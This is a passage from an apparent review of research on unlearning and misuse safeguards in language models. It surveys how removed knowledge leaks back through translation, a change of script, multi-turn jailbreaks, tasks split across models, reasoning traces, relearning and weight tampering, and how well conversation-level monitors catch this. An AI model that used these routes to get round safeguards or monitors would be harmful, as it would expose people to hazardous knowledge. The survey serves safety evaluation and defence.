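RMU was weakest in Russian for 27 of the 70 models compared, and in English for 10. Both languages have plenty of text online, so a developer who tests only languages with little online text would miss these gaps.

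Teaching a fact raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the language of teaching, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. RMU left 8.9 per cent of the gain when only the question was translated and 36.5 per cent when both were, but the second gain was only about a fifth as large. The amounts left may therefore be similar on average, although far more remained in some languages.

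### One question in two scripts

Translating a question changes its words as well as their written form. In Hindi, researchers can change only the script, because people write the same sentence in either Devanagari, the native script, or Roman letters. Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn facts using questions in one script, then tested it with questions in both. The answers were always in Devanagari.

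One question was about the main genre of Kalkidan Abera, an invented author. After unlearning with Romanised Hindi questions, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Roman letters. It fell only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.

The pattern held on average across 16 runs with SimNPO and RMU, in both directions. Each run stopped after 100 training steps instead of at a matched level of forgetting, so longer unlearning might have reduced the gap. Still, the language, the words and the required answer were all the same, so the safeguard in this example depended on the written form of the question. Skow and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested suppress particular routes to a fact but leave its meaning accessible.

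The benchmark's evidence on English paraphrases is weaker. After SimNPO, questions rephrased with a modal verb such as "can" or "might" made the correct answer more probable than other paraphrases did in 67.6 per cent of comparisons. But the figure was 77.7 per cent before unlearning, and only 28 questions had a paraphrase of this type. Some wordings evidently make the correct answer more probable than others do, with or without unlearning. The comparisons also don't measure how much more access a paraphrase gives than the original question does.

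### Facts taught in several languages

Real facts often appear online in more than one language. In a further experiment, Skow and colleagues taught models the same facts in six languages, then used SimNPO to unlearn them in only one. On average, the models kept between 72 and 88 per cent of their access to the facts in the other five. When models had learned the facts in a single language, they had kept only about 18 per cent in other languages after SimNPO.

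The experiments used different sets of languages, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. A model that learned about Velden only from English text may rely on that learning when it answers in French. If its training also included French text about her, it may be able to answer without it. Unlearning that looks effective on a fact taught only in English could therefore fail on a widely known fact.

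The obvious remedy is to unlearn the fact in every language in which the model learned it. The researchers tried this and used another model to judge the written answers. The table gives average percentages across nine models.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that fully reveal the fact | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3 | 3.1 |
| Best three of six | 19.6 | 12.9 |
| All six | 13.7 | 16.9 |

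Unlearning in all six languages greatly reduced the leaks, but produced more than five times as much gibberish as unlearning in English alone. The average probability fell at least 95 per cent of the way to the reference, but an average can fall that far while a minority of facts remain easy to retrieve, and 13.7 per cent of the written answers still gave the fact in full.

Translating a forget set into every language would also be expensive, so Skow and colleagues developed COVER, which chooses a few languages in advance. It compares how a model represents harmless sentences and their translations, then picks the languages whose representations best match those of the other languages. When it chose three languages out of six, COVER left 7.8 to 27.3 per cent less access in the other three than an average choice did. On news articles with human translations, the improvement was at most 6.1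 per cent for one model and 2.6 per cent for another. Even a good choice of languages leaves a substantial gap.

### Forgetting that spreads too far

CLLPU, another multilingual benchmark, gives very different results. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about recent events in ten languages, then applied unlearning in one language. Each fact to forget has a similar fact to retain. For example, facts about Hurricane Helene are matched with facts about Hurricane Milton, another Atlantic hurricane of 2024.

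The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over the ten languages of unlearning.

| Model | Forget, same language | Forget, other languages | Retain, same language | Retain, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Never-taught reference | 7.4 | 7.4 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
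| Gradient difference | 2.0 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 10.5 |
| NPO | 0.6 | 3.3 | 68.4 | 28.3 |
| SimNPO | 3.1 | 6.5 | 73.0 | 32.4 |

Shao and colleagues describe forgetting across languages as incomplete because scores on the forget set were higher in the other languages than in the language used for unlearning. But even those higher scores were below the 7.4 per cent scored by the reference, which was never taught the forget set. By that standard, the methods forgot too much on average in every language.

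The retained facts suggest why. After SimNPO, the model answered questions about them as well as before in the language used for unlearning, but less than half as often in the other languages. The retain set was only in that one language, so nothing protected the same facts in the others. Much of the apparent transfer of forgetting was therefore a general loss of facts like these in the other languages, though some was selective, since accuracy still fell much further on the forgotten facts than on the retained ones.

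The averages also hide failures in particular language pairs, and results in one direction are a poor guide to results in the other. After unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference, answers to English questions still scored 0.519 for word overlap, compared with an average of 0.208 for the reference. After unlearning in English, answers to Bengali questions scored only 0.009.

Shao and colleagues also tried to make the models forget facts in one language while keeping them in the others. This might suit a rule that applies in only one place, although it isn't removal in the usual sense. Every method failed, with exact answers in the languages meant to keep the facts falling from 76 per cent to 12 per cent or less.

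Rewording a question rarely recovered the unlearned facts. The researchers had taught and unlearned each fact with one core question per language and held back three other wordings for the test. On the forget set, word-overlap scores for the new wordings ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 1.6 points higher than those for the core question.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In both studies, the researchers taught models facts in several languages and used SimNPO to unlearn them in one. Skow and colleagues found that most of the access to the facts remained in the other languages, whereas Shao and colleagues found that, on average, none did. Teaching in several languages therefore can't explain the difference in results.

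The difference more likely comes from when the unlearning stopped. Skow and colleagues stopped as soon as the model came close to the reference in the language of unlearning. In CLLPU, training continued well past that point, reaching 3.1 per cent with SimNPO, compared with 7.4 per cent for the reference. The extra training could have spread the forgetting to other languages and caused the damage to retained facts there. This remains a hypothesis because the models and the facts also differ between the studies. Researchers could test it by measuring CLLPU's models when they reach 95 per cent forgetting.

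The scoring may contribute too. A model that gives the correct answer, Porto, a probability of 0.3 and Lisbon 0.4 would usually write "Lisbon" and fail an exact-match test despite having considerable residual access. This can't be the main reason, though, because Skow and colleagues' models also revealed the facts in more than half of their written answers after unlearning in English only.

The benchmarks may not conflict on paraphrases, because Skow and colleagues compared paraphrases with each other, while Shao and colleagues compared them with the core question. Shao and colleagues' comparison was also unlikely to reveal a leak. The models already scored so low on the core questions that little knowledge may have been left to recover, and they did worse on unfamiliar wordings even for facts they were meant to retain, scoring up to 20.7 points lower than on the core question.

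A fairer test of paraphrasing would be to teach a model each fact in many wordings, stop the unlearning once it reaches the reference level in one wording, and report *R* separately for each of the others. If *R* stayed near zero for all the others, the forgetting would not depend on the wording.

### Which language did the model learn from?

A developer may not know which language a model learned a fact in. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, therefore separately varied the languages used to teach a fact, unlearn it and ask about it. They used English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and trained models to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.

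With Qwen2.5-7B, unlearning worked well when it was done in the language the facts were taught in. The model initially scored 99 out of 100 in Turkish on facts taught in Turkish. Unlearning in Turkish lowered that score by 95 points, while unlearning in English lowered it by 55 and in Russian by only 16. When the facts were taught in English, unlearning in German lowered the English score by 17 points, from 93. A developer who removes a fact only in English could therefore leave much of it accessible in the language the model learned it in.

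Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning transferred most strongly between languages that share a script and a family. Many of the other language combinations provide little evidence, because the models knew little in them before unlearning. For instance, facts taught in English initially scored only 10 to 15 in the other four languages, so even complete forgetting would have lowered the scores only slightly.

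Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, taught facts to Aya-Expanse 8B in ten languages and found that unlearning in one language caused forgetting mostly in that language. Similarity in syntax predicted transfer between languages better than the other similarity measures they tried, but the correlations were only 0.35 to 0.40. That accounts for at most 16 per cent of the variation, too little to let a developer skip testing a language because it resembles one already tested.

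When Farashah and colleagues trained a model to unlearn stereotypes instead of facts in English, the effect spread to all the languages they tested. That may be because stereotypes are more widely shared across a model's languages than facts about an invented author. A simpler explanation is that the model may have partly learned to choose "Unknown" in multiple-choice questions. Every question had that option, the training rewarded it, and the format was the same in every language. The researchers also needed an extra term in the loss to stop the model from giving neutral answers to unrelated questions.

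## Do safeguards hold against indirect questions and long conversations?

A reworded or translated question still asks for the content outright, but people can also reach the content without ever doing so. Someone who wants to know Mara Velden's birth city could approach the subject gradually over a long conversation until the model names Porto. They could ask separately about the country, the coast and the river, then work out the city themselves. Or they could ask a question whose answer implies the fact, such as which river meets the sea in Velden's birthplace, or which botanists were born in Porto.

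Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that a stepwise conversation still has to end in a forbidden answer, which an output filter could block. Someone who splits a task never needs a forbidden answer, so the filter would have nothing to block.

### Conversations that approach the content by steps

In an early study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human testers hold conversations with versions of Llama 3 8B protected by four different defences. The testers' success rates on HarmBench exceeded 70 per cent, compared with reported single-digit rates for automated single-message attacks on the same defences. Against three of the defences, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

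The testers also recovered biology knowledge from a model unlearned with RMU. On 43 WMDP questions without answer options, their success rate was 26 percentage points above that of the six attacks combined. They had no technical training in biosecurity, so they probably didn't supply the answers themselves. RMU had held up well when researchers reworded multiple-choice questions, but the knowledge was evidently still in the model.

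The study doesn't show how much the length of the conversation mattered, because it compared people using many messages with programs using one. About 92 per cent of the successes on HarmBench took more than one turn, but nobody tested how often the same people would have succeeded with a single message.

Later studies automated the user's side of the conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one language model play a persistent user and scored every reply from three open-weight models. The share of safe replies fell from between 85 and 100 per cent at the first turn to between 38 and 61 per cent at turn 11 and between 15 and 44 per cent at turn 101. The test used only two harmful prompts, so the exact rates mean little. A model's earlier unsafe replies also stay in the conversation and may make further unsafe replies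 more likely, so the decline need not mean that refusal weakens gradually.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful comparison of models. It uses 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models usually get wrong. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The second column of figures gives the best result from three single-message jailbreaks.

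| Model | Asked directly | Single-message jailbreak | Stepwise conversation | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 20.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 13.0 | 50.6 |

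A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a score well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing means the model mostly refused. By this measure, OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on direct questions and in stepwise conversations, but much less when the task was split into parts. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points are not informative.

The stepwise conversation beat the best single-message jailbreak for only one of the seven models. This seems to conflict with *MultiBreak* (2026), which found that conversations succeeded more often than single adversarial prompts with the same aims, and more often as the number of turns rose. Each study compared particular attacks, and conversations look more dangerous when compared with a weak single-message attack. Brown and colleagues allowed only 12 calls to the model per question, so they didn't test very long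 conversations.

Developers' own reports suggest that newer models are performing steadily more than they are improving rapidly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes its behaviour over several turns as in line with that of Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline replies in a new set of conversations about elections. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better, in both single messages and conversations, with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service. Performance on single messages and performance in conversations can also change separately. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models.

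Rates from different reports are hard to compare because the tests and scoring rules change. Anthropic updates its conversation tests to keep up with new adversarial behaviour. According to *Section 8*, an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, appropriate replies in conversations about self-harm rose from 64 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 94 per cent. The digest attributes the rise to updated graders, so it may not reflect better behaviour alone. *MT-JailBench* (2026) scored the same conversations with different judges and found that the measured success rate changed substantially, because judges disagree about when partial progress counts as success.

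Training on whole conversations can help, much as past-tense examples helped with past-tense requests. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trained small models that handle both images and text this way. On an independent benchmark, a safety index for whole conversations rose from 0.50 to 0.81, and attacks succeeded less often at every conversation length tested.

### Splitting a task into harmless parts

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a split task as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful aim, although no single request does. A model that refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one would therefore answer every request in the series.

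*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that testing models one at a time can miss the risk of using them together. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A strong, safety-trained model can do the difficult part, and a weaker model that doesn't refuse can do the rest. Each may look safe on its own, the strong model because it refuses and the weak one because it lacks the ability.

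Jones and colleagues' main experiment used 300 programming tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never produced such code alone, and Llama 2 70B did so at most 3 per cent of the time. Together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Claude wrote ordinary working code, which it had no reason to refuse. They conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable harm without producing anything harmful. But the gain depended heavily on the weaker model: Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25 per cent of the time alone and 31 per cent with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged all the code, and no security experts checked it.

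In Brown and colleagues' tests, a weak model split each question into smaller ones, put them to the strong model and combined the replies. Splitting raised GPT-5's score from 1 to 51 per cent. Part of the higher score comes from guessing, because the weak model alone could get up to about a quarter of the questions right. After allowing for this, GPT-5 added roughly 26 points, compared with 49 for GPT-4o.

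A further test suggests that the gain came from avoiding refusals rather than from better reasoning, because splitting the questions made results worse when a strong model was willing to answer the originals. Refusal still gave some protection, since GPT-5 answered only 48 per cent of the smaller questions. But if those questions are harmless, refusing them is over-refusal, and it also denies answers to students and researchers who ask the same things.

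A content-keyed safeguard that checks answers one at a time can't keep content from someone who splits a request into parts and combines the answers, even if it recognises the content in every form. When the parts go to separate conversations or different models, no single system handles a request whose answer would convey the content.

How much this matters depends on what the strong model adds. Brown and colleagues measure "misuse uplift" as the success rate with the strong model's help minus the rate with the weak model alone. They found that web searches and weak models were enough for most existing safety tests, so success on those tests is weak evidence of uplift. If the harmless parts are in textbooks, withholding them delays a determined person only slightly. The concern is greater when the parts require expertise that few people have.

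### How much harmless answers reveal

Glukhov and colleagues give the argument a mathematical form. They distinguish an attacker who tries to force a forbidden answer out of a model from one who only wants to infer it. An evaluator can judge the former's success by reading the answer, but has to judge the latter's by what the attacker now believes. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before using the model, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

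*L* = *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

The logarithm measures how much the belief has grown. Multiplying by *p*₁ gives more weight to growth that leaves the attacker confident, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts 100 times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone considers 100 cities equally likely to be Velden's birthplace. Three answers reveal that the city is in Portugal, that it is on the coast, and that it lies north of its country's capital. Separately, these facts leave 10, 20 and 50 cities, but together they leave only Porto. With natural logarithms, the answers leak 0.23, 0.08 and 0.01 on their own, or 0.32 in total. Together they leak log 100, or about 4.6, which is 14 times as much.

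A developer might try to limit the leakage from any single answer to some small amount ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the leakage from *k* answers is then at most

*k*ε + *D*,

where *D* depends on how the answers relate to one another. In the example, no answer leaks more than 0.23, so *k*ε is about 0.7 and most of the 4.6 has to come from *D*. A check that reads one answer at a time has no way to measure this term.

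They also describe a safeguard that enforces the limit by returning nothing some of the time. If *L*_max is the most that any single answer could leak, the system gives its real answer with probability

*t* = min(ε/*L*_max, 1).

With ε at 0.23 and *L*_max at 2.3, nine answers in ten would be blank, and harmless users would lose the same share of the model's usefulness on these questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for any safeguard that limits leakage in this way, and it is most severe when the harmless user needs the same information as the attacker. The result is more useful as a proof than as a design for a safeguard, because applying it would require a list of every forbidden question and knowledge of what attackers already believe.

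The experiment used WMDP questions that a guard model had flagged as unsafe. With a small Mistral model as the attacker, splitting the biology questions gave an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a jailbreak. Splitting also triggered the filters less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. Splitting had a clear advantage for biology with both attackers tested, but for chemistry with only one.

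### Tracking a conversation or a user

If messages are harmful only in combination, a safeguard has to assess more than one at a time. Anthropic's exchange classifier does this within one conversation. Brown and colleagues tested how much better a system could do by tracking a user across several conversations.

Brown and colleagues first checked single messages with Llama Guard 3. It scored 0.71 for jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 for parts of split tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The low scores for split tasks are unsurprising because a part was labelled harmful if it came from a question that models refuse and harmless if it came from an ordinary WMDP question, so two similar messages could have opposite labels.

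Their alternative rates every message for harm and keeps a record of up to 30 of each user's highest-rated messages. A language model reads these together and decides whether to block the user. With Llama 3 70B as that model, the score rose from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86. With the fine-tuned guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on using a model that can recognise a pattern across messages. The method still produced many false alarms when harmful messages were a small share of a user's history. It also works only if the provider can link conversations to the same person.

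Pramod and colleagues studied monitors that process a whole conversation between a user and an agent. Their benchmark includes 582 harmful split tasks and 583 harmless counterparts. Monitors that evaluated the agent's actions scored up to 0.95 at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, so a system with access to all the parts can often recognise the combination. This figure is hard to compare with Brown and colleagues' 0.86 because the model and dataset differ and the tools were simulated.

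A monitor has to recognise a harmful conversation in time to prevent the harm, so Pramod and colleagues count a warning as timely only if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that achieves the overall aim. For split tasks, this window was typically 10 messages long, yet every monitor they tested timed its warnings poorly. A warning that comes too early interrupts work that may be harmless. In Velden's case, a monitor that objected after the model had given the last clue would have identified the problem correctly, but too late to protect anything.

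### Several-step questions after unlearning

Unlearning might be better suited to indirect questions, because a model that has lost a fact can't use it as a step in its reasoning. *Breaking Chains* (2024) tests this with chains of facts in which the end of one is the start of the next. For example, a model that knows who runs Tesla and where that person was born can name the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive. If the model forgets either fact, it should no longer be able to answer. *Breaking Chains* acknowledges that how far forgetting should reach along such chains is debatable, since facts connect to many others.

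Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, extended the test to six forms of reasoning. In one of their chain questions, the model has to name the continent on which Louis Joseph held citizenship, without any mention of France. Other forms refer to the subject by an alias, ask the model to rule out alternatives, or make it reason backwards from a consequence that is false. They score forgetting as

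*F* = 1 − *a*_after/*a*_before,

where *a* is the model's accuracy before and after unlearning. The table gives *F* in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. A negative figure means that accuracy rose. Task vectors remove knowledge by subtracting the change in weights that training on the material produces, and PALU makes the model less certain about the first tokens of an answer.

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Alias | Ruling out alternatives | Reasoning backwards |
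|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 69.1 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 61.5 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

Forgetting varied greatly with the form of the question, but indirect questions did not always weaken it as expected. NPO reduced accuracy more on direct questions than on any of the indirect ones shown here. RMU cut accuracy by over 80 per cent on questions that used aliases or required ruling out alternatives, compared with 22 per cent on direct questions. A developer who tested only direct questions and chains, as most earlier benchmarks do, could easily misjudge either method.

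Not all of the remaining accuracy shows that the model kept the fact. A model that never learned it might also do fairly well when the question rules out some of the possible answers. The score compares each model only with its own earlier version. Testing a model that was never taught the fact would show how much of the accuracy comes from the question itself.

The same problem affects another of the study's findings. Qian and colleagues sampled answers to questions that the models seemed to have forgotten, drawing on the models' probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token. This recovered answers to a larger share of several-step questions than direct ones in 14 of 18 combinations of model and method. They conclude that unlearning mainly suppresses direct recall and leaves deeper connections intact. That may be right, but a lucky guess is also more likely on some several-step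 questions, because they ask for a continent rather than a country and there are far fewer continents.

A correct answer to a multi-step question can also show that a model retains a fact without revealing that fact to the user. If the model says that Velden was born in Europe, it may have inferred this from Porto, but the user learns little about the city. Naming the river would identify the city. An evaluation should therefore report separately whether the model can still use a fact and how much its answer discloses.

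### Forgotten answers in the model's reasoning

Unlearned content can appear in a model's written reasoning even when the final answer leaves it out. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added reasoning to TOFU's questions about invented authors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on this material, then tried several ways of unlearning it.

The table shows how completely the model forgot, on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer scores combine word overlap, similarity of meaning and factual agreement with the original answer. The reasoning scores combine a step-by-step comparison with the original reasoning and a judgement by GPT-4o.

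| What the training changed | Answer, 1% forgotten | Reasoning, 1% forgotten | Answer, 10% forgotten | Reasoning, 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer becomes "I don't know" | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Answer and reasoning both become "I don't know" | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning ends in uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Gradient ascent on the reasoning only | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

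Teaching the model to answer "I don't know" to 1 per cent of the questions worked very well on the answers but hardly at all on the reasoning, because the training didn't target the reasoning. The model might work out that Velden was born in Porto and then say that it didn't know. Teaching the model to reason its way to uncertainty gave a better balance, but no method in the table did well when the forget set grew to 10 per cent of the questions.

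Even if a provider hid the reasoning from users, forgotten answers could still come back, as they sometimes did when Yoon and colleagues made the model answer with little or no reasoning. At one point in training, the model that had learned to say "I don't know" in both places appeared to have forgotten completely under normal conditions, but its answers still overlapped heavily with the true ones when it skipped the reasoning. The question was the same, so the safeguard depended on how much the model reasoned. The study covers a single model, and GPT-4o wrote the reasoning used to train it, so other reasoning models may behave differently.

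### Content supplied in the prompt

Even after perfect unlearning, a model can still learn from information in its prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that unlearning is therefore not enough to control what a model can do. In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If the developer removes the tiger completely, the concepts "big" and "striped" remain because the definition of a zebra uses them. A user can then describe a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

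They call this "ununlearning". Let *M* be the original model, *M*′ the unlearned one and *x* a question about the removed material. With a suitable description *d* in the prompt,

*M*′(*d* + *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*).

A reference model that was never taught about tigers could also learn about them from the description. An unlearned model could therefore match the reference perfectly and still produce the content. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this, but it would also remove what the model knows about zebras.

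The argument is much stronger for skills and derivable knowledge than for isolated facts. A user who puts Velden's birth city in the prompt already knows it and gains nothing when the model repeats it, which is why Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their argument. Cases are harder when a user supplies a little information and the model works out much more, as it might in chemistry. The paper gives examples rather than measurements, so it doesn't establish how often a short description is enough for the model to work out the rest.

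Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter requests and answers even after exact unlearning. They expect filters to have limits too, because whether a message is harmful can depend on its context. They also warn that a model's refusal to give one particular recipe may reveal to the user which recipe is worth looking for.

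## Is the forgotten content still in the weights?

The tests described so far vary the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. A model could pass all of them and still hold the forgotten content, because very different weights can produce the same outputs. With some of those weights, a few training steps may be enough to make the model produce the content again.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English text alone. They then trained the first model to match the reference's predictions in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. That match nearly satisfies the formal definition of unlearning, which compares only outputs. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the matched model learned it much faster than the reference.

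A third model, trained from random weights on the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. All three models behaved almost identically before the fine-tuning, so the model that relearned Korean quickly must have kept something in its weights from its earlier training. The result was the same when the forgotten material was multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues compared predictions only on samples of text, but a larger sample would not have revealed what the weights still held.

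### Recovering some facts by training on others

An evaluator can look for leftover knowledge by relearning, which means fine-tuning an unlearned model on a little of the forgotten material to see how fast the rest returns. But fine-tuning also teaches the model, so if the evaluator trains it on a sentence about Mara Velden's birth in Porto and it then answers "Porto" when asked for her birthplace, the answer may come from the new training.

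In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this by training on some forgotten facts and testing others. Suppose a company has made a model forget the birthplaces of 1,000 unrelated people. An evaluator fine-tunes the model on 800 of the birthplaces and asks for the other 200, including Velden's. Nobody could work out Velden's birthplace from the other people's, so if the model now reliably gives the right cities, they must have been in its weights all along. The training can bring them back because it reverses a general tendency to withhold birthplaces.

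Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of mutual information, *I*. Let θ be the weights before unlearning, *U*(θ) the weights afterwards, and *Y* the answer to a question that nobody could guess. Unlearning has removed the answer if

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0.

If a fact has been removed from the model, a different true answer would not have changed the final weights in any predictable way. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the test estimates it. High accuracy on the held-out facts shows that information remains. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is gone, because a better method might still recover the facts.

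The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three ways of unlearning: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. The facts came from three sources that the model had learned from in pretraining, its original training on a large body of text. One was the years of twentieth-century events, another was general knowledge from MMLU, and the third was WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Deeb and Roger retrained each model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. They measured

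recovery rate = *a*_unlearned / *a*_original,

where both values are accuracies on the held-out questions after the same retraining. Retraining the original model too matters, because practice with the question format can raise any model's score.

The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method that had kept the model's other abilities nearly intact. This slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 70 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 62 per cent. Guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average, so the unlearned model would still have regained most of the original's advantage over guessing, about 81 per cent.

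Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the set of years so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25 per cent. Retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material.

They also checked that the retraining wasn't teaching the held-out answers, using randomly generated birthdays and a model that had never seen them. After retraining on some of the birthdays, the model scored 31.2 per cent on the others. This is slightly above guessing, but it is the highest result from a search over training settings. The same check is impossible for the pretrained facts because no version of Llama 3 exists without them, so the independence of those facts depends on how carefully the researchers chose the questions.

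Retraining might fail to recover forgotten facts if unlearning suppressed each one separately rather than the whole topic. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to forget some of them by changing only the second half. This guaranteed that the birthdays remained in the earlier layers. The model also had to forget selectively, because it was required to retain other people's birthdays from the same list. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the forgotten birthdays from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent.

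The test could still miss facts if each one is hidden in a different part of the model. It also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which researchers can't easily divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

### Why facts added by fine-tuning can mislead

Results for the birthdays differed from those for the pretrained facts in the main experiment. After gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. Guessing alone would give about 26 per cent if the original model scored 98 per cent, so the model seems to have recovered little of the information. RMU again left most of the information recoverable.

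Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. This explanation is uncertain because they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. But TOFU and the multilingual studies by Skow and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues also add facts by fine-tuning before removing them. Unlearning may therefore look stronger in these studies than it would be on pretrained knowledge, so their leaks are more informative than results that show no leak.

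### Comparing prompts with changes to the model

Łucki and colleagues also found, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, that light fine-tuning can restore much of what unlearning seems to have removed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests can also predict how a model will respond to prompts. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved a total of 65 models at several stages, and tested each one with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of change to its activations or weights.

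To compare the methods, they calculated

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − guessing).

A score of 1 means the model can only guess about hazardous biology and has lost nothing else. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best version of each method.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best change to the model | Unlearning score |
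|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

Representation rerouting, which redirects the model's activations on hazardous text, had the best score. Prompts raised the model's accuracy by only 2 points, but changing the model raised it by 40. An evaluator who tested only prompts would have thought the knowledge was gone. Only TAR mostly withstood changes to the model, but its models struggled to write fluently.

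The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. Some of the examples were biology papers, so the design doesn't rule out new learning as strictly as Deeb and Roger's does. But so little text is unlikely to have taught the models most of what the original knew.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with a confidential prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, and the same was true of 60 models. So if fine-tuning recovers little, an unknown prompt will probably recover little too. But prompts can recover little even when fine-tuning recovers a lot, as representation rerouting shows.

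Milder changes were better indicators of which models were vulnerable to prompts. The effects of pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and of fine-tuning on unrelated text both correlated with the success of prompts. However, all the models came from one original model, and many were successive versions of each other, so these patterns may not hold for other models.

### Never teaching the content

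If removing knowledge after training is so difficult, a developer could try to keep it out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. In the strictest version, they discarded all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

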